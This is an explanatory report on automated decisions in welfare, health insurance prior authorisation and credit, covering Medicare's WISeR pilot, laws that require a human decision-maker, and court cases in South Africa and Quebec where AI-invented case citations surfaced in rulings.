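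Some agencies go further and award benefits without an application. American schools match their enrolment lists with food assistance records, and children who appear in both get free meals. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, uses a similar method for renewals. A state must first try to confirm from wage data and other records that someone still qualifies. If it can, coverage continues without the person doing anything; otherwise, the state must ask for information before ending coverage.

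In 2023, many states' software for automatic renewals wrongly checked the income of a whole household instead of each member's eligibility. A child can qualify at a higher family income than a parent, but these systems didn't automatically renew the child's coverage if the parent no longer qualified. If the family then didn't return a form, the child lost coverage. Federal officials found the error within months and made about 30 states fix it. Nearly half a million people, many of them children, got their coverage back.

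### Should software only be allowed to say yes?

These cases suggest that software should be allowed to approve claims, but only people should refuse them. Freddie Mac's mortgage software worked this way. Robodebt and MiDAS did the reverse by automating accusations. When software can only approve claims, a missing record delays the claimant's payment instead of taking away her income.

However, the rule doesn't fit all the evidence. In the Dutch scandal, people made the adverse decisions, but they applied an unjust rule. Centrelink's fortnightly system automatically reduces payments as well as raising them, and it works because its information is recent. In the Medicaid error, the software couldn't end anyone's coverage, but when it failed to approve children, their families had to go through a paper process that many didn't complete.

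Automatic approvals can also be wrong for a long time without anyone objecting. The US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced software to rate veterans' disabilities, and the software awarded significantly more than human raters would have. Staff overrode only 2 percent of its 1.4 million ratings, according to research that Charette describes. A veteran who receives too much has little reason to appeal, so the agency has to find these errors itself. Taxpayers pay for them, and the veteran may too if the agency later asks for the money back.

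How the software handles a missing fact seems to explain more than whether it approves or refuses claims. Robodebt filled the gap with an average, and MiDAS treated silence as proof of intent. In well-designed renewals, the agency asks for the missing information. This still saves caseworkers' time on every claim that the agency's records can settle, but the agency has to pay staff to deal with the rest. Both failed systems got much of their expected savings by avoiding that staff work. Meers and colleagues call the decision to accept averages "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", because officers no longer had to obtain payroll records.

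### Why the accounts showed savings

An agency that wrongly demands money from a claimant gains from the mistake until someone makes it pay the money back, whereas a lender that wrongly refuses a borrower loses at least the profit on one loan. Until the agency repays the money, the cost of its error to others is larger than the total cost, because the total subtracts the agency's gain.

Suppose an agency sends false debts of $2,000 to 1,000 people, and 70 of them appeal and win. The agency cancels $140,000, collects the other $1.86 million and records it as recovered overpayments. If reviewers caught 40 percent of the false debts before the letters went out, the agency's recorded savings would fall by $744,000, and it would also have to pay the reviewers. Reviewers would therefore look more expensive in the agency's accounts the more false debts they caught.

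The appeal rate in this example comes from Michigan, where claimants' appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases and the agency later reviewed another 62,784 that nobody had appealed, so about 7 percent of the cases went through an appeal. The agency's funds from fraud penalties and related collections grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year, according to Charette. Refunds and the later settlement totaled about $41 million, less than that increase. This suggests that repayment alone was a weak deterrent, though it doesn't prove that the state made a profit, because some of the penalties were valid and the state also paid for lawyers and two years of reviews.

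Claimants had a formal right to appeal. In FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a federal appeals court listed several levels of appeal. It ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims because the notices and hearings offered to the four claimants in the case violated no clearly established law. The lower court had found that many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal. For them, MiDAS was a machine decision without practical appeal, the last of the six arrangements described at the start.

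In Australia, the average amount recovered was about A$2,000, which is a lot for someone on benefits but too little to justify hiring a lawyer. People who won at the tribunal usually had only their own debt set aside, while the software went on averaging everyone else's income. A class action finally made the scheme a loss for the government by combining hundreds of thousands of small claims into one large enough to be worth taking to court.

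### New pressure in the United States

A US budget law from July 2025 gives states new reasons to automate, because it requires Medicaid checks that few states could do by hand. Under a new work requirement, many adults will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering to get Medicaid. States must enforce this from January 2027 unless they get an extension. They must also recheck these adults' eligibility every six months instead of once a year.

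Much of states' wage data is quarterly, the same kind that led to errors in MiDAS. A person can meet the new requirement by earning at least $580 in a month. If her record shows $1,800 for a quarter, she averaged $600 a month, and approving her on that basis would at worst cover someone who earned too little in a month. If it shows $1,500, she averaged $500 a month but may have earned all of it in the one month that counts, so using the average to end her coverage would repeat Robodebt's mistake.

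The law requires states to use existing records where they can and to give people 30 days to respond before ending their coverage, but people who don't respond can still lose it. When Arkansas enforced a similar work requirement in 2018, more than 18,000 people lost coverage before a judge stopped it. A survey found that most of the people the policy targeted already worked enough or should have been exempt.

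The second reason is that states will have to pay for errors in food assistance. From October 2027, a state with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more must cover between 5 and 15 percent of the benefits, which the federal government used to fund in full. A state that distributes $1 billion a year and has an error rate above 10 percent would owe $150 million. The AI-flagged checks simulated in the food assistance research described earlier would cost much less.

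Making the state pay for its errors only partly addresses the costs that fall on families, because the error rate used to set its bill counts only the amounts paid to households that receive benefits. The rate includes overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful refusals, which officials track separately. If a state is unsure about a family's income, it can avoid the risk of a higher bill by refusing the family. Software that a state tunes to reduce this error rate could therefore turn away eligible families and still meet its target.

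### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted most of the recommendations, at least in principle, and promised to put people "back at the centre" of services. Its Attorney-General's Department began consulting on the legal framework in late 2024.

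Parliament has passed narrower changes. In 2024 it replaced the tribunal that had heard Robodebt appeals and revived the Administrative Review Council, which can investigate problems that recur across many decisions. This addresses a weakness of the old tribunal, which kept finding the same error but could not stop it. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney concludes that the reforms protect individual rights better and may reduce systemic harm, though this has not been tested, but that they do little about the more powerful structural causes of that harm.

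From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations covered by the act, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. Claimants will be able to find out that such a program exists, but the amendment doesn't entitle them to a decision by a person.

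## Who gains when AI reviews requests for medical coverage?

A health insurer, like a benefits agency, keeps the money when it wrongly refuses to pay. Many American insurers require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment or risk not being paid for it. The doctor sends the patient's records, and the insurer checks them against its coverage rules. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the US government's own Medicare insurance, made nearly 53 million of these decisions in 2024 (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*).

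Insurers have a legitimate reason to check requests for coverage, but little financial reason to check their own refusals. A clinic that charges for each procedure earns the same fee whether or not a spinal injection helps, and the insurer and the patient pay for the useless ones. Suppose an injection costs the insurer $1,000. If the insurer wrongly refuses it, the patient stays in pain, the clinic loses its fee and the insurer saves $1,000, unless the untreated problem leads to a bigger bill later. Delay can also save the insurer money, because some patients give up or change insurers while they wait.

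### Doctors who signed in bulk

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described how Cigna, a large American insurer, handled some claims for care that patients had already received. Software compared each diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna would cover for it. Company doctors then signed refusals for the claims that did not match, in batches and without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

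Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests and did not stop anyone from getting care, since the review came afterwards. But patients could still get a bill for the test. Cost helps explain the practice. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, a five-minute review costs about $17, which may be a large part of the price of a cheap blood test. But a doctor cannot exercise medical judgment in 1.2 seconds, so the software was in effect deciding these claims, even though the doctors had formal authority over them.

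Reviewers using UnitedHealth's software, nH Predict, may have had time to read the file but little freedom to disagree with the software's estimates. It uses the records of past patients to estimate how long someone will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, families of Medicare Advantage members alleged that UnitedHealth used these estimates to overrule doctors and stop paying too early. The health news outlet STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, or about five hours on a 20-day stay.

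UnitedHealth says that the tool helps plan care and that its medical directors decide on coverage. The plaintiffs allege a 90 percent error rate, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. That rate can't be applied to members who don't appeal, and according to the plaintiffs only about 0.2 percent do.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that doctors and other clinical staff would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether the company kept that promise. The case could then move to the exchange of evidence, but the judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. Internal records of how often reviewers departed from the prediction, and what happened to those who did, would be much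 better evidence than a doctor's signature of whether clinical staff made the decisions.

### Medicare's AI pilot

The government's own Medicare insurance had rarely required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. A technology company in each state reviews requests for 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. The pilot excludes emergency care.

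A doctor can ask the company for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. CMS therefore calls prior authorisation optional, but the company reviews the case either way. The company should normally answer a request for approval within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026).

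CMS expects the companies to use "enhanced technology" alongside clinicians but doesn't prescribe what the AI does. Cohere Health, the company in Texas, told Medscape Medical News that its technology only automates approvals and is "never used to deny care" (reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026). Clinicians handle the more complex cases. This is exception handling in which the software can only approve, as in Freddie Mac's mortgage system. Much less is known about the other companies' software.

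CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal of a prior authorisation request. Patients can also lose coverage without a medical judgment. The company can dismiss a request with missing details, such as an invalid patient number, without considering whether the patient needs the treatment. If a doctor treats a patient first and then doesn't send the records within 45 days, Medicare denies the claim. Michigan's unemployment system also counted a failure to reply against people, but here the doctor's office has to reply, and it isn't accused of fraud.

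The technology company makes the final judgment, even though another contractor formally pays the claims. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the claims contractor approves or denies payment based on the technology company's decision. Whether the company's software has the real authority depends on what its clinicians see and how long they have. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, questions whether the clinicians have enough time and authority to override the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026).

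If the company rejects a request, the doctor can resubmit it as often as she likes and ask to speak to one of the company's clinicians. But only a denied claim can be formally appealed, and the clinic can't file a claim until the patient has been treated. So before anyone can appeal, the clinic must provide the treatment knowing that Medicare will at first refuse to pay. Many clinics probably won't take that risk for an expensive implant, so a patient's ability to appeal depends on the clinic's finances.

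### What a refusal is worth

CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare doesn't spend. For each refusal that qualifies, the payment is

payment = B × (1 − D) × 25% × Q

B is Medicare's average spending on the treatment in that area, and D is the share of such claims that Medicare was refusing before the pilot. Q is a multiplier between 90 and 100 percent, based on quality measures such as accuracy and speed. If B is $2,000, D is 5 percent and the company gets the top quality score, it earns $475 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. With the lowest quality score, it earns $427.50 for a refusal.

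CMS has tried to make wrong refusals unprofitable. A company loses its payment if the doctor wins on appeal or gets approval by resubmitting within 120 days. It also pays for handling every resubmission, and it can collect only once per patient for the same treatment.

How well this works depends on how many doctors fight back. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests, 1,500 of which break the coverage rules. If it refuses only those, and none of the refusals is reversed, it earns $712,500. Now suppose it also refuses 1,000 valid requests and half of those refusals are reversed. Even if its quality score falls to the bottom band and it spends $50 on handling each of the 1,000 disputes, it ends up with $805,000. If three quarters are reversed, it gets about $698,000 and would have done better to be accurate. (The request numbers, prices and costs are invented.)

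CMS can also withhold payment or end a company's contract, which are more serious threats than a 10 percent deduction. These threats work only if CMS notices when a refusal is wrong. The agency has promised regular audits, which matter most for refusals that nobody disputes.

The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so they earn no more from a refusal than from an approval. A health technology consultant told Think Global Health that payment from savings, which the pilot uses, is common in private equity deals but not in government programmes. This way of paying companies also weakens one of the pilot's better ideas. CMS wants the companies to steer doctors towards suitable treatments, and suggests prompts that appear while a doctor is filling in the request. If a prompt persuades the doctor not to order a pointless procedure, Medicare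 saves money and the patient avoids the procedure, but CMS doesn't pay the company because there was no refusal.

### The first year

Within three months of the launch, CMS had written to four of the six companies about problems. EFF published the letters in October, and Hanson describes them in the Newsweek report *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Company and state | Problem CMS raised |
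|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients by late February |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of refusals |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after a one-month extension |

Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said the technical faults had not affected its clinical reviews. These explanations are plausible, since CMS launched the pilot only six months after announcing it. A month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. That was the safest option, but doctors in Ohio later complained of waiting weeks for answers.

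Records described in the EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, September 2026) show that one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved.

In Texas, which has the most detailed approval figures, about 62 percent of requests succeed on first submission, rising to 84 percent after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If the software approves the first group and doctors consider the rest, doctors approve 22 of every 38 requests that reach them, which would be good evidence that they don't just sign off on the software's results. But some of the rise may come from clinics supplying missing paperwork, and a company with mediocre software could get the same figures by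 approving few requests at first.

Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 92 percent of requests in full or in part in 2024. Comparing WISeR's approval rate with theirs gives only weak evidence of wrongful refusals, because CMS chose services for the pilot that it thought doctors were overusing. An independent clinician would have to re-examine a sample of the refusals to estimate how many were wrong. Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

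The harm from delay is easier to see. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two weeks. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), a KFF Health News investigation, describes a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who has had regular spinal injections for several years. In February he drove two and a half hours to his clinic, learned that he now needed approval, and had to make the trip again about a month later. Cohere says that most requests it approves get an answer the same day, but many of these patients previously didn't need approval, so faster software can still leave them waiting longer than before.

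The delays don't seem to have made the companies money, because CMS pays them for refusals and slow answers lower their quality scores. Medicare may save some money if patients give up, but the warning letters suggest it wanted the backlogs cleared.

### The agency's case

Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no benefit to patients, according to Kiowa County Press' *Medicare’s new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*. CMS argues that unnecessary procedures can also injure people, and says it is applying existing coverage rules earlier, not writing stricter ones. Staff manually review less than 1 percent of ordinary Medicare claims, and most reviews done after payment leave the agency trying to recover money it has already spent. A clinic also learns from an advance check whether it is likely to be paid.

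That is a good argument for reviewing these services, but it doesn't show that companies should earn a commission on refusals. CMS could pay a fixed price for the same reviews and judge the companies on accuracy. The savings may also be smaller than the pilot's aims suggest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicts a modest effect in the first year, because skin substitutes account for most of the spending on the listed services, and that spending has grown largely because of higher prices. Prior authorisation doesn't affect prices, which CMS has addressed separately with new payment rates.

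CMS also exempts doctors with good records from the reviews. A doctor who makes at least 10 requests and has 90 percent approved is exempt for at least a year, and a company may set a lower threshold. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) sets it at 80 percent. The exemption saves staff time on both sides and leaves more decisions to the patient's own doctor. While it lasts, a company can ask for no more than 10 sets of records a year. Even if all 10 are in order, the true share of improper claims could still be as high as 26 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level, so CMS is accepting some waste in exchange for less paperwork.

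The future of the WISeR pilot is uncertain. A Republican-controlled House committee voted in June to cut off its funding, but a Senate attempt to repeal the pilot failed in July by 46 votes to 50. The current spending law, which leaves WISeR running, expires on 11 December 2026. CMS has considered adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances in later years. A three-week backlog would do far more harm with these services than it does with most of those now in the pilot.

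### Laws that require a clinician's decision

Several states have responded to cases like Cigna's by requiring a clinician to make or approve refusals. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas bars companies that review care for insurers from making such refusals "wholly or partly" with an automated system. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

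Arizona's wording comes closest to addressing the problem at Cigna, where a doctor officially made every refusal. Texas and Arizona are also in Medicare's WISeR pilot, but their laws apply to state-regulated insurers and don't govern the pilot, which is federal. Most large employers' health plans pay claims from the employer's own money, and state insurance law largely doesn't apply to them either.

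Regulators have published little about whether insurers comply. They can easily check that a doctor's name is on a refusal, but they need internal records to learn how long the doctor spent on it. ProPublica got its figure of 1.2 seconds from such records. Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit automated systems, and an audit could compare review times and override rates across companies.

Carefully reviewing refusals would not take many doctors. If Medicare Advantage plans refused 8 percent of their 53 million requests in 2024, spending five minutes on each refusal would take about 350,000 hours, or about 200 doctors working full time. At $200 an hour, this would cost the whole industry roughly $70 million a year. If the average refused treatment costs $1,000 and the doctors reverse one refusal in ten, insurers would pay about $420 million for the extra treatments, six times what they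 paid for the reviews. For anything more expensive than a routine test, the doctors' pay may be a smaller obstacle to careful review than the cost of the care they would approve.

### When doctors use AI too

Doctors and hospitals now use language models to write requests and appeals, which could remove some of the insurers' advantage. Suppose a clinic earns $150 from an injection and spends $60 of staff time on resubmitting a refused request. Resubmitting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 40 percent. If AI cuts the cost to $6, that threshold falls to 4 percent. Clinics would then challenge many wrong refusals that they used to accept, and the WISeR companies would lose their payments for those refusals. In the example of the company with 10,000 requests, that could make wrong refusals unprofitable.

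The same tool also makes it easier to resubmit requests that deserve refusal, and to describe a patient in whatever words best fit the coverage rules. If clinics used to challenge 250 of every 1,000 refusals and now challenge all of them, the company's clinicians have four times as many resubmissions to consider. The company could approve more requests the first time, hire more clinicians, or give each case less attention. Giving each case less attention is the cheapest option, and a rule that requires only a clinician's signature allows it. The clinicians could then end up like the reviewers at the software company, where output grew faster than reviews.

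AI doesn't make every step cheaper. A doctor who disagrees with a WISeR refusal can ask to speak with a clinician who specialises in the patient's condition, which takes up both people's time. The time needed discourages weak challenges and gives the company a reason to avoid refusals it can't defend. It also favours large hospitals over small clinics, since a rural doctor with a full waiting room may have no time for the call, even if software wrote the request in seconds.

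## Do legal requirements for a human decision-maker hold?

Laws that require a clinician to make refusals apply to one industry, but the European Union has a general rule. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples are automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention.

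The rule has three exceptions. An institution may automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A bank that qualifies for an exception can therefore let software refuse applicants and then offer them an appeal.

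Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the bank can also avoid it by having an officer take a real part in each decision. Applicants then lose the rights that come with the article. European regulators' guidance requires the officer to have the authority and competence to change the result, so a routine signature isn't enough. But to enforce this, a regulator has to find out what the officer does with each file.

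### When the score is the decision

Credit bureaus complicate the rule, because one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. In Germany, a bank turned down a woman, known in court papers as OQ, after the credit bureau SCHUFA sent the bank negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

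The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. If the argument had succeeded, neither company would have owed her a full explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three exceptions. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains.

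The court looked at real authority, so the bank's formal authority to lend to OQ didn't settle who had decided. The Wisconsin court in the Loomis case required much less, since it let a judge use a score as long as the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling depends on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. The law is much less clear when low scores lead to refusal less often. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another refuses 70. The ruling covers the first bank's use of the score, but the second could argue that its officers decide. The Wisconsin bail judge usually agreed with the risk tool even without seeing its output, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that officers rely on the score. A court would need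 to know what the bank's officers decide when they don't have it.

A later case dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found her not creditworthy enough. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company doing the check had used her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

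This kind of explanation makes an appeal more useful. A woman who learns that the software would have approved her with £300 more monthly income can see that it left out her second job and correct the error, which she couldn't do if she knew only her score.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in credit, hiring, public benefits and courts. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and override the output. Institutions that use them must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. The act doesn't generally require a person to decide each case, so an institution might comply by having an employee monitor a thousand automatic decisions from a dashboard.

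These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the change, which was the first substantive amendment to the act. According to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products.

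In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The change would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seemed to agree at first. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the Council, where they negotiate EU laws, dropped the change. The Council settled its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*) and now has to negotiate with the European Parliament. Until they agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

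Britain has already moved in the direction the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and since February 2026 organisations have been able to make most significant decisions automatically without qualifying for one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

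| Rule | What it covers | What the person gets | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | A ban with exceptions; usually human intervention on request when one applies | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, even if a person decides | An overseer who can override the system | Delayed until December 2027 or August 2028 |
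| UK 2025 act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention on request | In force |
| California privacy rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal | Compliance due in January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Technology that materially influences important decisions | Reasons, correction of data, human review within limits | Due to start in January 2027 |

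California's privacy agency first drafted rules that also covered software that substantially helped a person decide, but the final version leaves that software out. To fall outside the rules, a company needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An officer with two minutes per file would probably not meet that definition. But a company whose officers do meet it doesn't have to give applicants any of the new rights, however much the score influences the officers. Much of the data that banks use for lending is also exempt, because a federal privacy law covers it.

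Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, which would have given people an appeal with human review "if technically feasible". Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law requires human review of an adverse decision only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. A person's right to a human reviewer therefore depends partly on the reviewer's cost, which is the reason for removing reviewers.

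### Can people do the oversight that the law asks of them?

Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them depend on people recognising when an algorithm is wrong and correcting it without making its good answers worse, which people mostly can't do.

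Much of the evidence described earlier supports this, including the bail judges' overrides and the many unsound fraud findings that Michigan's investigators let through. Training didn't prevent automation bias, so the AI Act's requirement that overseers be aware of that bias may not help much.

Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making bad tools acceptable. An agency that could not defend letting a secret or unreliable formula decide can defend using it as advice, because an official has the last word. If something goes wrong, that official gets the blame instead of whoever chose the tool. The Loomis ruling fits this argument, because the judge's freedom to disregard the score helped make a secret formula acceptable.

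This second argument is plausible but harder to test. Green supports it with reasoning and examples but doesn't compare governments that have oversight rules with similar ones that don't. Some agencies would probably have bought the same tools without such rules. Michigan automated its fraud findings to save money and staff, and didn't need a promise of human oversight to justify it.

The same evidence could also support the opposite policy of letting a good algorithm decide, because people can make its decisions worse. Green instead concludes that if a tool is acceptable only because someone will catch its mistakes, and nobody can catch them, the agency shouldn't use it. Both conclusions can be right for different tools. Letting the software decide makes sense when its error rate is low and the institution knows what counts as an error. It makes much less sense for Michigan's software, which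 treated an unanswered letter as a sign of dishonest intent.

Human reviewers also do more than catch errors, and Green's evidence about accuracy doesn't measure the rest of what they do. The Michigan staff who were reluctant to accuse people of fraud slowed a harsh policy, whether or not they were good at spotting individual mistakes. An official can also refuse to carry out an order she thinks is unlawful, or tell a claimant which document is missing.

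### Better review, earlier justification or later appeal

Institutions can fix some of these failures by arranging review differently, and can check whether the change works by planting false recommendations, as described earlier. A law could require the results of such tests instead of a signature. California's definition moves slightly in this direction by listing what the reviewer has to know and do, but a company can satisfy it with a training course and a job description, without showing that its reviewers catch errors.

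Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its staff can perform the oversight it promises. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

This would have been useful in Michigan, where the agency would have had to explain how a ticked box could prove fraud. It might not have worked in Australia, where officials left income averaging out of their Robodebt submission to Cabinet and could have left it out of a public justification too. The proposal therefore needs someone outside the agency who can demand documents. It also suits governments better than banks, which don't normally need public approval for their lending methods.

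The UK relies mainly on appeals after the decision, which saves staff time but does nothing for people with good cases who never appeal.

To see how much that matters, suppose software refuses 3,000 loan applicants, 200 of them wrongly. If officers review every refusal and catch 40 percent of the mistakes, they correct 80. At $15 a case, this costs $45,000. Now suppose the lender drops the review and offers appeals, which it handles more carefully, at $60 each, so that 80 percent of the wrongly refused people who appeal succeed. If 20 percent of the wrongly refused appeal, and 5 percent of the others, the lender hears 180 appeals for $10,800 and corrects 32 mistakes. The lender has saved $34,200, and 48 more people have lost a loan they should have had. (All these figures are invented.)

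Appeals would correct as many mistakes as the officers did only if half of the wrongly refused people appealed. In Michigan, people appealed only a small share of the fraud cases, although the penalties were enormous. More people would probably appeal if they received an explanation like the one the CJEU requires, or if the refusal notice had a button that sent the file to a person. A regulator could also check a sample of uncontested refusals to estimate how many mistakes the appeals missed.

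### When a judge's citations don't exist

Courts have begun to consider whether judges can hand a decision to AI. So far, the evidence that a judge has done so has mostly been citations of judgments that don't exist, because language models sometimes invent convincing ones.

In *FJL v TGO*, a South African divorce case, a father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father pursued an appeal. The father's lawyers then found about a dozen errors in the ruling. Some citations led to unrelated cases, some quotations were attributed to the wrong judgments, and one cited case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist. Lawyers for both parents agreed that the errors were real and that the mother's barrister had not supplied them.

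Three judges heard the appeal and upheld the order on 31 July 2026 (High Court of South Africa, *FJL v TGO*). Two declined to discuss AI because they thought the order was right in any case. Judge Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about the errors. She called AI the most plausible explanation, certainly for the fictitious case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it. She wrote that she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine".

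Her remarks therefore didn't decide the case, and they don't bind later courts as a ruling on AI would. The father's practical remedy was that Opperman reconsidered the question using real law, and she came to the same answer. The acting judge was referred to the Legal Practice Council, which can investigate professional misconduct (Milo, 2026, *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*).

India's Supreme Court takes a stricter view. In a ruling of 2 July 2026 that Opperman quotes, it declared that a decision relying on fake AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they did not affect the result. This gives judges a strong reason to check citations, but one false reference can also invalidate a correct ruling, and the parties must then pay to argue the case again. In a dispute about where children go to school next term, the delay from a second hearing could do more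 harm than the error.

The right to a human judge is hard to enforce because judges deliberate in private. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, a commentary by a South African law firm, notes that the errors came to light only because the father's lawyers checked the citations, and that South African law has no procedure for finding out how a judge drafted a ruling. The problem will grow as the software improves, because a model that cites only real cases and quotes them correctly would leave the losing side with no citation errors to find, even if the judge had signed its draft unread.

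### An arbitrator loses his award

A Quebec court went further in April 2026 and set aside an arbitrator's decision. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute choose a private person to settle it, and courts rarely interfere with the result. The arbitrator had dismissed a medical clinic's C$1,225,000 claim against a health authority because the clinic had missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. The article and all the rulings he relied on were fictitious.

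The court decided that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and failed to review the result. It didn't require expert evidence that he had used AI. According to translated extracts published by the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2026), the judge reasoned that a party could reasonably believe a closer look at the law would have changed the arbitrator's mind. The parties had to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

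The arbitrator gave a trade publication a different account, which Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) quotes. He said that he had written the award from his own view of the facts and the contract, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he didn't check. If this is true, he made the decision and the tool supplied only the justification. The fake citations are consistent with both accounts, because they prove that he didn't read his sources but not that software chose the winner.

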